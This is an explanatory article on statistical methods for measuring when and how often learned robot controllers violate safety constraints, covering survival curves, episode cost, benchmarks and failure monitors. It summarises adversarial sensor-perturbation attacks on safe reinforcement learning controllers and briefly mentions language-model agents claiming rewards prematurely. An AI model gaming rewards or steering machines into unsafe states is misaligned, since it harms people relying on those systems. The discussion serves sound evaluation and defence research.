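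The test works best when one hazard is a constant multiple of the other. If one controller is worse early and the other is worse late, the differences cancel. Take the earlier pair of controllers, one failing in 30% of episodes at step 10 and the other in 40% at step 900, with 1,000 episodes each. The first controller has 150 more failures than expected at step 10 and 165 fewer at step 900. The total is −15 with a standard deviation of about 12, which gives a p-value of 0.21. The test therefore finds no significant difference, although the violation rates differ by 4.7 standard errors in favor of the first controller and the restricted means differ by 18 in favor of the second.

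Medical researchers often use the log-rank test even when survival curves cross. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* cites a review of 175 studies in which 47% had crossing curves, and 70% of those used the test. *Crossing survival curves* explains that curves generally cross because survival times vary more in one group than in the other.

In *Which test for crossing survival curves?* (2022), Dormuth, Liu and colleagues reconstructed the data from 18 cancer trials with crossing curves. The log-rank test detected no significant difference in any of them, while at least one of ten other tests detected a difference in nine. Dormuth and colleagues had chosen 15 of the trials partly because the log-rank result was not significant, so these figures don't show how often the test fails in general. The most sensitive test, which combines several weighted versions of the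 log-rank test, detected differences in eight trials. Two tests based only on the restricted mean detected differences in three, and very different curves can have equal restricted means. Dormuth and colleagues advise starting with a test that can handle crossing curves, instead of first testing whether the hazards are proportional.

A regression can show how much the hazards differ. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models when language-model agents first claim a reward too early, within a limit of 20 steps:

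log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = α_t + xβ.

The term α_t lets the baseline risk change from step to step, and x indicates the experimental condition. For two attacks, e^β would be the ratio of the odds of a violation at the next step. Using a single β means assuming that this ratio is the same at every step, so crossing curves are a problem here too.

Six attacks make 15 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false alarms on average if no attacks differed. *Beyond Bonferroni* develops tests for several groups at once. In its simulations, the log-rank test adjusted for multiple comparisons had the most power when hazards were proportional, but lost most of that power when curves crossed.

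### PhAIL: whole curves on a real robot

Arkhangelskiy applied many of these methods to real robots in PhAIL, published in May 2026. Four learned controllers, all trained on the same 449 demonstrations, used the same type of robot arm to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another. Software picked the next controller at random, and the operator didn't know which one was running. The benchmark has about 990 episodes, including 396 in which people operated the arm remotely.

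PhAIL measures time to success, so a shorter restricted mean is better:

| Controller | Restricted mean per object | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 10.5 s | 10.3 to 10.8 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 69.0 to 86.4 |
| OpenPI π0.5 | 77.7 s | 69.2 to 87.0 |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 85.8 to 117.6 |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 147.0 to 185.6 |

The intervals come from resampling whole episodes, because placements within an episode share a starting arrangement and so are not independent. The intervals don't include the variation that retraining the controllers would add.

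Which policy leads depends on the summary statistic. GR00T leads by the overall restricted mean and by the share of objects placed within 30 seconds. OpenPI leads by the ratio between the policy's restricted mean and the human's, averaged over the four object types. ACT leads by the probability of beating a human on a single placement. ACT has more very quick successes than the other two but is slower overall, so its curve crosses theirs.

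To test whether two controllers differ at all, Arkhangelskiy uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between their curves:

D = max |F_a(t) − F_b(t)| over all t.

PhAIL calculates D for each type of object, averages the four values and computes a p-value by bootstrapping over episodes. On random subsets of the data, this test detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80% of the time with 25 episodes per controller and object, and between OpenPI and ACT with 30. Tests based on the restricted mean or the success rate at 30 or 60 seconds did not reach 80% for either pair with up to 30 episodes. When Arkhangelskiy compared groups with no true difference, the test wrongly found one about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

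These detection rates are probably too optimistic, because drawing subsets from the full data assumes that any gap in that data is real. For OpenPI and GR00T, the test found a difference in 63% of subsets of 30, yet the full data gave a p-value of 0.12. PhAIL also claims that the test needs about 30 times fewer episodes than a comparison of success rates, but the two episode counts are for detecting different effects. The count for success rates is for detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, while the average gaps between the curves were 12 to 18 points.

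The methods also apply to time to failure if a violation takes the place of a success. The higher curve is then worse, and an episode that ends at the goal is treated the way PhAIL treats a lost object. Each episode has only one first violation, so the bootstrap has to group episodes by trained controller and layout instead of grouping placements by episode.

The advantage in sample size may not carry over to rare violations. PhAIL's controllers complete many of their placements, so their curves rise far enough to separate. The gap between two failure curves can't exceed the higher of the two violation rates. If two controllers break the constraint in 1% and 2% of episodes, their curves are never more than 2 points apart, whatever the timing. With 30 episodes of each, there is a 40% chance of seeing no violations.

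## What changes when episodes continue after a violation or end early?

Survival curves and restricted means use an episode only up to its first violation, so they are the same whether testers stop the episode there or let it run. The violation rate doesn't change either. Episode cost does, because it counts every violating step, and stopping early leaves out any later ones.

### Cost depends on how long the episode lasts

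If each step costs 0 or 1, the cost C of an episode is

C = ρ × L,

where L is the number of steps executed and ρ is the per-step violation rate. Suppose the horizon is 1,000 steps. One controller drives into a hazard and wrecks the robot at step 50, which ends the episode. Another clips hazards now and then but keeps driving to the end:

| | Crashing controller | Surviving controller |
|---|---|---|
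| Steps executed | 50 | 1,000 |
| Violating steps | 20 | 30 |
| Per-step violation rate | 40% | 3% |
| Episode cost | 20 | 30 |

By episode cost the crashing controller is safer, and it is the only one of the two that meets Safety Gym's limit of 25.

The per-step rate ranks this pair correctly, but it can also make a controller that crashes look safer than one that survives. If a controller drives cleanly for 499 steps and crashes on step 500, its rate is one violation in 500 steps, or 0.2%, far below the surviving controller's 3%. Both cost and per-step rate should therefore be reported with the episode length.

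For averages over many episodes, the identity holds only if ρ is the total number of violating steps divided by the total number of steps. If one episode has 50 violating steps out of 100 and another has 9 out of 900, the average cost is 29.5, which is the pooled rate of 5.9% times the average length of 500. Averaging the two episodes' rates instead gives 25.5%, which would imply a cost of 127.5.

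Training has the same problem. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or inferred rewards, has two tasks in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until the horizon or step into a third state that ends the episode. Each step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes does well on the −1 task without learning anything useful, and badly on the +1 task. A safety test that reports only episode cost resembles the −1 task, because an extra step can add to the total but never reduce it.

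### A drone with more crashes and a lower cost

*Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that this happens in practice. Its revised version, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, is the source of the earlier example of a small vehicle on an indoor track.

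Their attacker can't see inside the victim controller and doesn't know the safety constraint. It records the victim's normal behaviour to learn which situations the victim avoids, and trains a substitute for the victim controller. At each step it uses these models to work out a small change to the sensor readings that should push the machine towards a situation it normally avoids. A fixed budget limits the size of the change.

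On DroneCircle, a simulated drone task, a larger attack budget raised the cost per executed step from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that terminated early from 4% to 94%. The total episode cost fell at the larger budgets, so someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the attack had become weaker.

The identity explains the fall in total cost. Per-step cost grew 2.9-fold, so total cost falls if episodes shrink to less than about 35% of their previous length.

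### Counting the steps that the robot never drove

For the real vehicle, Fan and colleagues repair the measure by treating the undriven steps after an exit from the track as violations. If a segment should last H steps but ends at step L with V violating steps, its repaired cost is

C′ = V + (H − L).

In the earlier example, the crashing controller's cost becomes 20 + 950 = 970, while the surviving controller's stays at 30.

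The repair makes the cost depend on time to failure. If leaving the track is the only violation and always ends the segment, the average repaired cost is the segment length H minus the restricted mean time to failure, to within one step. In a 300-step segment, 69% of the segment counts as unsafe if the exit comes at step 93, and 89% if it comes at step 35.

The formula assumes that a vehicle that leaves the track would have stayed off it until the end of the segment. This is reasonable if the vehicle has hit a wall, but it overcounts unsafe steps if the vehicle would have steered back after 20 steps. The result also depends on the planned length of the segment. In a 600-step segment, the exit at step 93 would make 85% of the steps unsafe. The formula should be applied only to episodes that end in failure. If a robot stops because it has reached its goal (a competing event), the remaining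 steps shouldn't count as unsafe.

### Time still separates attacks when nearly every run fails

In a stronger setting, the vehicle left the track in 9 of 9 segments, compared with 17 of 19 before, and median survival time fell from 93 steps to 35.

The violation rates, 89% and 100%, are no evidence of a difference. If the two settings were equally dangerous, both safe segments would fall among the 19 in the weaker setting by chance 45% of the time. The median exit times differ by a factor of 2.7, but testing that gap would require individual exit times, and it is uncertain with only nine segments in the stronger setting. The stronger setting changed both the attacker's level of access and the size of the perturbation, so the faster exits can't be attributed to the larger perturbation alone.

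A constant hazard shows why the rate is so uninformative here. With a median of 93 steps, the share of segments that fail within 300 steps would be

1 − 0.5^(300/93) = 89%,

which happens to match the observed rate. With a median of 35 it would be 99.7%. An attack that halved the median again, to about 17 steps, could add at most 0.3 percentage points to the violation rate.

### Running the same attack under both stopping rules

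In a separate paper presented in May 2026, Fan and colleagues tested each attack twice, with 200 episodes per setting. They reported the violation rate for runs that stopped at the first violation and the average cost for runs that continued after it. The attacker infers the safety rule from recorded runs and interferes only when the robot's safety margin is small compared with the previous 20 steps.

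These are the results for the strongest version, in which the attacker knows both the controller and how the robot moves:

| Task | Safe episodes before attack | Safe episodes under attack | Cost before attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 96% | under 10% | 1.30 | above 400 |
| Swimmer | 72% | under 10% | 3.67 | above 100 |
| PointGoal | 41% | 10% | 9.19 | above 60 |

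The paper calls the 96% a success rate, which presumably means the same as the safety rate it gives for the other two tasks.

Under attack, the robot broke the constraint in about 90% of episodes or more on all three tasks, but the attack did not cause all of those violations. The PointGoal controller was already unsafe in 59% of episodes without the attack, partly because of a strict definition that counted coming within 5 cm of an obstacle as a violation. The attack added 31 percentage points on PointGoal, compared with at least 86 on PointCircle. As with the backdoor attacks, both the violation rate and the cost should be compared with a baseline from the same controller without an attack.

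In the runs that continued after a violation, unsafe PointGoal episodes averaged about 16 violating steps before the attack (9.19 divided by 0.59) and more than 66 under it. The violation rate rose by half, but it doesn't capture this more than fourfold increase within unsafe episodes. The stopped runs would also have given the time of each first violation without extra work, but the paper doesn't report those times.

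It does report the average cost divided by the perturbation size. For PointCircle at a perturbation of 0.2, the table lists 0.57. The same calculation would give more than 2,000 for the continuing runs and between 4.5 and 5 for the stopped runs, where an episode costs at most 1. The table must use a different scale, so its values are hard to interpret.

The baseline problem is starker in the first version of Fan and colleagues' demonstration-based study. On a task called BallRun, the victim's average episode cost was already 146 before any attack. The table lists a violation rate of 100% for every attack on that task, including some that reduced the cost.

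That version also defines the violation rate differently, as the share of episodes whose total cost exceeds the task's limit. One attack on BallCircle produced a violation rate of 0%, although its average cost of 2.4 means that at least some episodes contained unsafe steps. When episodes continue, readers therefore have to check whether "violation" means one unsafe step or a total cost above the limit.

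### The longest run of violating steps

Time to failure ignores everything after the first violation, and episode cost ignores how the violations are arranged. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that depends on the arrangement. Let d be the longest unbroken run of violating steps in an episode and l the episode's length. The algorithm collects a batch of one or more episodes between updates, and each batch gets the score

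MCC = the largest value of d/l in the batch.

The expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) is the average of this score over many batches during training. Eckel and colleagues also calculate it for each third of training and can restrict the average to the worst batches.

The Point robot from the first example was in hazards on steps 312 to 320 and 700 to 705. Its longest run was 9 steps, so d/l is 0.009. If the 15 violating steps had been consecutive, d/l would be 0.015 and the cost would be the same. The measure doesn't record when the longest run began, so it complements time to failure but can't replace it.

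In a simple navigation task, two training algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, had the same cost per step over the whole of training, 0.11. Their EMCC values were close in the first third of training, at 0.47 and 0.56. In the last third they were 0.20 and 0.50, meaning that WCSAC's violations came in much longer stretches. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. But the finished controllers rank the other way. CPO's had an average cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, and WCSAC's had 0.01. These results are averages over three seeds, so they are stronger evidence that the measures can disagree than that either algorithm is better.

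EMCC is divided by episode length, which is meant to stop early endings from hiding danger. In a hopping-robot task whose episodes can end early, the algorithm TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episode cost than SAC-LB in the first third of training, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76.

However, EMCC partly depends on how the algorithms collect data. TRPO-Lagrangian gathers ten episodes per batch on this task while SAC-LB gathers one, and the largest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value. This could explain some or all of the gap, but it can't explain why CPO, which also gathers ten episodes per batch, scored lower than WCSAC.

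### Bursts, and the steps after conditions change

A robot that works without a break has no natural episodes, so testers need another way to locate its violations in time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses rates over windows of steps. Let v_t be 1 if step t is a violation and 0 otherwise. The peak rate is the highest violation rate in any window of W steps:

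PeakRisk = max over t of (v_(t−W+1) + … + v_t) / W.

Two other measures are timed from a change in conditions, such as traffic becoming denser. EarlyViol is the average violation rate over the first 1,000 steps after a change. TailViol is the average rate from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after it.

Suppose a robot runs for 10,000 steps with 100 violations, and conditions change at step 5,000. If the violations are spread evenly, all of these rates are 1%. If all 100 fall in the 500 steps after the change, the overall rate is still 1%, but the peak rate (with W = 1,000) and EarlyViol are both 10%, and TailViol is zero.

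Tomashevskiy tested a simulated car that merges onto a motorway, using ten seeds for each method:

| Method | EarlyViol | PeakRisk | TailViol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Extra penalty in training | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield that replaces risky actions | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The combined method was best just after a change, while the shield alone was best on the other two measures. The combined method's lead is weak, because the 95% intervals for 4.4% and 5.1% are each about ±1 percentage point.

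A more basic problem is that the table's two middle rows contradict the stated formulas. PeakRisk and EarlyViol both use windows of 1,000 steps, so EarlyViol is an average of rates that can't exceed PeakRisk. In those rows, however, EarlyViol is higher than PeakRisk.

Conditions also had a 50% chance of switching at each step, so the 1,000 steps after one switch contained about 500 more. This made EarlyViol close to an ordinary average over the whole run, which Tomashevskiy partly acknowledges by noting that further switches can fall inside the windows. The measure would be more informative in a test where conditions change rarely enough for the controller to settle between switches.

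### Violations per opportunity

Some controllers have few violations because they do very little. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, address this in a benchmark for robot arms doing simulated household tasks. Many of its rules apply only after a particular event. For example, letting go of an object triggers the rule that the object must come to rest safely. The benchmark counts the triggering events, N, and the violations, V, and reports

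violations per opportunity = V / N.

Episodes continue after a violation. The monitoring program records the violation, waits until the robot has recovered, and then applies the rule again, so one episode can contribute several violations of the same rule. This matters most for collisions. On the main set of tasks, episodes with at least one collision violation averaged between 3.1 and 4.5 of them, depending on the controller.

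Suppose two controllers run for 100 episodes each:

| | Active controller | Stalling controller |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 1,000 | 50 |
| Violations | 50 | 5 |
| Violations per episode | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Violations per opportunity | 5% | 10% |

The stalling controller looks ten times safer per episode but is twice as likely to break a rule when one applies. If it had no violations in its 50 opportunities, V/N would be zero, and the stalling would not be visible there either. Huang and colleagues therefore add a coverage measure, the number of different rules an episode triggers divided by the number triggered in reference demonstrations of the task. A controller that triggers two rules out of eight has 25% coverage, so its safety record is little evidence of how it would behave when the other six apply.

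Real failures don't always involve stalling. In these tests, failed episodes triggered more events than successful ones on tasks of similar complexity because the robots kept retrying and bumping into things. Failed episodes triggered fewer distinct rules, but they had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity.

The clearest use of the measure is a comparison of three versions of the controller GR00T N1.5 that differ only in their training data. From the weakest version to the strongest, task success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations and opportunities for them both fell by 26%. The rate per opportunity stayed between 4.9% and 5.5% in all three, with overlapping intervals, so the better-trained robot was no less likely to break a rule when one applied.

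Counting violations per opportunity instead of per episode changed the explanation for GR00T's improvement, but when Huang and colleagues compared different controllers, both measures ranked them in the same order.

The paper also tests one version of GR00T with a long list of instructions to put safety first. The instructions cut the share of episodes with a violation from 71.8% to 65.1%, but task success fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. Without the success rate, the instructions would look like a modest improvement in safety. The paper gives different baseline figures for this version elsewhere, so only the before-and-after comparison is useful.

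## When does it matter how soon a controller fails?

When a controller fails matters if someone can use the steps before a violation to prevent it. It also affects whether a test is long enough to reveal a fault, and how well the result predicts a longer deployment. In some situations, only the probability of failure matters.

### Enough time to step in

Suppose a sensor fault begins at the start of every episode. A monitor takes 30 steps to recognize the fault, and a backup controller takes another 70 to stop the robot. Without help, controllers A and B from the first example fail in 60% and 20% of episodes. Suppose A's failures always come between steps 300 and 500, and B's between steps 20 and 80. In 1,000 episodes of each, the numbers of violations are:

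| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 600 | 200 |
| Monitor that catches every fault | 0 | 200 |
| Monitor that misses 20% of faults | 120 | 200 |
| Monitor that misses 40% of faults | 240 | 200 |

A fails three times as often as B but causes less harm if the monitor misses fewer than a third of the faults. B gains nothing from any monitor this slow. If the whole response takes r steps and the monitor misses a share m of the faults, the violation rate becomes

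F(r) + m[F(H) − F(r)],

where F(t) is the share of episodes with a violation by step t, and H is the horizon.

The mean time to failure doesn't determine F(r). Two controllers described earlier both fail in 20% of runs, after 100 steps on average. The first fails only at step 100, so a perfect monitor with a 50-step response would prevent every violation. The second has a constant chance of failing at each step until it either fails or reaches the goal. With the same monitor, it would still fail in about 8% of runs, because those failures come before step 50.

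### Deadlines in engineering standards

Car makers set a deadline of this kind under ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), the standard defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that detecting the fault and reaching a safe state must together take less time than this interval. If shutting the system off would be dangerous, as in a moving car, a fallback system has to take over in time. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) applies the same limit to the switch to the fallback.

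The standard uses the minimum time, so an average time to failure is the wrong number for setting the deadline. In the ten-episode example, the mean over failures was 100 steps, but a response that took that long would have prevented only one of the three failures. The smallest observed time is also an optimistic estimate of the true minimum, because more episodes can only lower it.

Engineers have little guidance on how to find the fault tolerant time interval. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires them to divide the interval between detection and reaction, but that the standard hardly explains how. According to *Process Improvements*, engineers usually judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. For a learned controller, testers could measure the times in simulation instead, if they recorded when each fault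 began.

Chemical plants and refineries have a similar deadline, the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. Only part of that time is available for a response, because an automatic shutdown begins when a measurement reaches its trip point. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) counts the available response time from there. Equipment can slow down with age, so Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* recommends a design that still meets the deadline when it does.

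### Recovery from faults and attacks

A machine still has to return to safety after an attack is detected. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, define recovery as returning the physical system to a target condition, such as a car parked on the shoulder of the road. They found 30 relevant papers from 2014 to 2023 and noted that far more research addresses detection.

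Some methods guarantee recovery within a time limit. *GeoShield* (2025) requires a system to be safe again within a fixed time D after a fault. An attacker who compromises F components one after another can extend that to F × D. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) checks such limits by formal proof. In one pedestrian-crossing scenario, the backup controller always restored a safer situation within five time steps, but not always within four. With faults of 33% or 50% on the pedestrian sensor, it could not guarantee recovery.

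*Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) studies how long a compromised system can run without being restored and still stay safe with a chosen probability. For a 95% probability, this is the largest time t after the start of the attack for which F(t) is at most 5%. A designer can compare this time directly with the response time, which isn't possible with a mean over failures.

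*Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) places the alarm boundary inside the safe region, because any delay in responding to an alarm at the region's edge leads to a violation. In *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023), the monitor raised the alarm 16.5 seconds after the violation in one attack and 30.3 seconds after it in another, and missed a third attack. A score based only on whether the monitor detected each attack would count the first two as successes.

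False alarms can also cancel out the benefit of stopping a robot early. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) returned simulated robots to saved points in their runs and compared different actions from each point, using 128,340 branches, to find the last point at which recovery was still possible. If the only response is to stop and reset the robot, then even with an idealized detector, needless resets lose more than early stops save once false alarms occur in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of cases.

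Suppose, for example, that 10% of runs fail, an early stop saves 200 steps, and a needless reset wastes 900. False alarms in more than about 2.5% of the successful runs would then outweigh the saving. This limit would be higher if a failure could injure someone, because preventing the failure would be worth more than the steps saved.

### Detectors that only watch the clock

Researchers often test failure detectors on recorded robot runs that stop when the robot succeeds and otherwise continue to the step limit. If every successful run ends by step 200 and every failed run lasts 500 steps, an alarm that always sounds at step 201 identifies every failure without using any sensor data.

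In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a detector could score this way. They applied the same calibration and alarm rules to a simple step counter and to FIPER, a published failure detector. Their main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. On PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the counter scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. Both detected nearly all the failures, but FIPER also raised an alarm in more than half of the successful runs. The counter matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks.

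A ceiling on this effect follows from the episode lengths alone. Let F_S(t) and F_F(t) be the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by step t. No detector that uses only the step number can have a balanced accuracy above

½(1 + D), where D = max[F_S(t) − F_F(t)] over all t.

The ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 published sets of runs that Li and colleagues examined. They confirmed the cause in 816 new episodes with the robot controller GR00T N1.7. The counter scored 0.500, no better than chance, when every run continued to a fixed length, and 0.965 when they changed only the stopping rule so that runs ended at success.

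One remedy is to compare only the runs still going at a given step. The counter then gives every run the same value, so it scores exactly 0.5. On PushT, FIPER did no better than chance here. Another remedy is a score that gives less credit for later alarms. The calibrated counter never significantly beat FIPER on this score, although the best possible alarm based only on time would still have beaten FIPER on two tasks.

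In a later test of 1,248 fixed-length episodes, camera images did improve failure prediction slightly over using the robot's movements alone, but by less than the target Li and colleagues had set. More importantly for anyone who needs time to react, the labels record only each run's final outcome, not when the failure began. An alarm 100 steps before the step limit may therefore come long after the robot has dropped the object. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the predictions give useful early warning or that intervening helps.

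### Tests that stop too soon

A test can also end before a slow fault has had time to cause a violation. Suppose that in 1,000 episodes of a controller, 50 fail early, spread evenly over the first 100 steps. Another 300 contain a fault that causes a violation after 400 steps on average, spread evenly between steps 280 and 520. The results depend on the horizon:

| Horizon | Violation rate | Mean over failures | Restricted mean |
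|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 7.5% | 130 | 287 |
| 500 steps | 32.5% | 338 | 447 |
| 1,000 steps | 35% | 350 | 773 |

The 300-step test catches only 25 of the 300 slow failures. Compared with the 1,000-step test, it gives a violation rate just over a fifth as high, which makes the controller look safer, but a mean time to failure just over a third as long, which makes it look worse.

A shorter test lowers both the violation rate and the mean failure time because it leaves out only the latest failures. To compare two tests with different horizons, a reader who has the individual failure times can cut both off at the shorter horizon.

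The failure times can also show that a test was too short. In the 300-step test, a third of the failures come in the last 20 steps, so the curve F(t) is still rising steeply when the test ends. A 300-step test would probably have missed many of the late failures on Circle in Jiang and colleagues' study.

### From a short test to a long deployment

Suppose 10% of episodes fail within 1,000 steps, and the robot will have to run for 10,000 steps without a restart. If the hazard is constant, an episode must survive ten periods that are each as dangerous as the test. For a deployment k times as long as the test, the predicted violation rate is

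1 − (1 − p)^k,

which is 65% in this case. The prediction is too high if the hazard falls over time and too low if it rises:

| Cause of the failures | Mean over failures in the test | By 2,000 steps | By 5,000 steps | By 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard ten steps away in 10% of layouts | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Constant hazard | 492 | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| Hazard that rises in proportion to time | 660 | 34% | 93% | over 99.9% |

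All three controllers have the same violation rate in the test, so we can't tell from the rate alone which prediction is right. The mean failure time can help, and 100 failures are enough to distinguish these three cases. But a mixture of early and late failures can also average about 500 steps, so the individual failure times are more reliable evidence.

The prediction also depends on whether the robot restarts. If it does ten separate jobs of 1,000 steps, each with a new layout, the chance of at least one failure is 65% in all three cases. The formula then only requires the jobs to be independent, and it doesn't matter when failures happen within each job.

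### Estimating rare falls without waiting for them

Researchers who study walking robots can estimate very long times to failure from short simulations. They call this estimate the mean first passage time. In *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Legged Locomotion Using Unscented Transformation*, Er and Ankaralı (2022) trace its use in robotics to Byl and Tedrake, who applied it to simple walking machines on rough ground.

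The method models the robot as a Markov chain. Researchers choose one moment in each stride, such as when the left foot lands, and record the robot's position and speed at that moment. From each recorded state, they simulate one stride under each disturbance they want to study. If a stride ends in a state unlike any they have recorded, they add it and simulate from there too. One state represents a fall, and the robot can never leave it. Researchers then use the probabilities of the disturbances to build a matrix of the chances of moving between states.

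The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 1, because a fallen robot stays fallen. The second-largest, λ₂, is the probability of completing the next stride once the robot has settled into its usual pattern of walking. The hazard is therefore 1 − λ₂ per stride, and the mean first passage time is

M = 1/(1 − λ₂).

A single M is valid only if the robot's starting state stops affecting its motion long before it falls. Saglam and Byl check this with the ratio (1 − λ₂)/(1 − |λ₃|), where λ₃ is the next eigenvalue, which should be close to 0. In a toy model of a traveller who wanders between European cities until reaching Istanbul, the ratio is 0.37. M is 7.5 days, which fits badly because the true mean ranges from 1.3 to 10.7 days depending on the starting city. The method would have the same problem in Safety Gym, where the layout stays fixed for the whole episode, so a dangerous layout keeps affecting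 the robot throughout.

Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, applied the method to controllers trained with PPO. The simulated robot had two legs with knees, weighed 70 kg and could move only forwards and backwards. They trained one controller on flat ground without disturbances and another with random pushes to the torso. Each transition in their Markov chain is a gait cycle of two footsteps, which takes about half a second:

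| Training | Pushes in the analysis | Mean gait cycles before a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Without pushes | in 60% of cycles, 4 kinds | 32 |
| Without pushes | in 20% of cycles, 4 kinds | 117 |
| With pushes | in 60% of cycles, 4 kinds | 10,467 |
| With pushes | in 2% of cycles, 16 kinds, none in the first 0.1 s | 958,000 |
| With pushes | in 2% of cycles, 20 kinds, some in the first 0.1 s | 4,900 |

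Under the same pushes, the controller trained with pushes lasted more than 300 times as long. The timing of a push also matters a lot. In the last two rows, adding pushes in the first tenth of a second cut the mean time to failure from about five and a half days of walking to about 40 minutes.

The longer of those times would be hard to measure with an ordinary test, because a single run would last 958,000 cycles on average and a precise mean would need many runs. Talele and Byl's chain had 20,660 states, and they simulated one cycle from each state with each of 20 pushes and once without a push, about 434,000 cycles in total. They could then change the probabilities of the pushes without running more simulations.

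The analysis also revealed dangerous combinations of pushes. It found no route to a fall when 600-newton pushes came only from the front or only from behind, but when both kinds could occur, the mean time to a fall dropped to 32,260 cycles.

The estimates are approximate because the method merges similar states. In the earlier example of a learned walking controller, the predicted time was about 30% too long. The method also requires a lot of computation for complex robots. Er and Ankaralı estimate that a million one-step simulations of a similar robot take more than five days, and propose an approximation that needs fewer simulations.

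### Time to failure inside a controller

Designers can also train a controller to delay failure. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) do this with a safety filter, which replaces a risky action with the closest one it classifies as safe. They train the filter inside a learned model of the robot, so its mistakes during that training cause no real failures.

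The filter earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the robot is safe and the model is confident in its prediction. Otherwise the run ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. If a run fails after T steps, the discounted total is

G = (1 − 2γ^T)/(1 − γ).

The value Q is the expected G from a given state. G is a concave function of T, meaning that each extra step adds less than the one before. By Jensen's inequality, the average of G is then at most the G of the average T. Rearranging gives the lower bound in the paper's lemma:

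E[T] ≥ log_γ[(1 − Q(1 − γ))/2].

Eisele and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so Q lies between −100 and 100. A value of 0 guarantees an expected time to failure of at least 69 steps, and a value of 90 guarantees at least 298.

The guarantee requires the true Q for the filter in use, but a neural network only estimates it. If the estimate is too high, the bound may be false. "Failure" here also includes entering a situation where the model's uncertainty is high, even if the robot is physically safe. The bound applies to the real robot only if the model is accurate wherever its uncertainty is low.

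A single Q value can't separate how often a robot fails from how soon. With γ = 0.99, Q is 90 both for a robot that fails immediately in 5% of runs and never in the rest, and for one that always fails at step 298. The bound holds for both, but it is very loose for the first, whose expected time to failure is infinite.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker. They ran each method with ten seeds, in episodes of at most 500 steps. During training, their method had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three alternatives, with at most one failure per seed on the cart task. Its reward was the highest of the safe methods on the cart task and similar to that of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe method, on the walker. Before it could start, however, it needed 30,000 steps of data for the cart and 4 million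 for the walker, collected without safety constraints. The experiments support using the filter to avoid failures, but they don't test how close the bound is to the real time to failure.

### When only the probability counts

If any violation is catastrophic and nobody can intervene, the safer controller is the one less likely to fail during the mission. In the earlier example, one controller fails in 30% of episodes, always at step 10, and the other fails in 40%, always at step 900. Suppose each must carry an irreplaceable instrument through a 1,000-step mission. The first completes 70% of its missions and the second 60%, so the first is the better choice, even though its restricted mean time to failure is much shorter. The time of failure would matter if the robot sent back useful data along the way.

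A controller with a long mean time to failure can still have a serious risk of failing during a single mission. Talele and Byl's controller with a mean time to failure of 10,467 gait cycles would have about a 9% chance of falling within the first 1,000.

When failures are very rare, the main difficulty is observing any at all. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) points out that testers need at least 1/ε episodes to be reasonably confident that the failure probability is below ε. In its example, a car maker that considers one accident worse than the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles.

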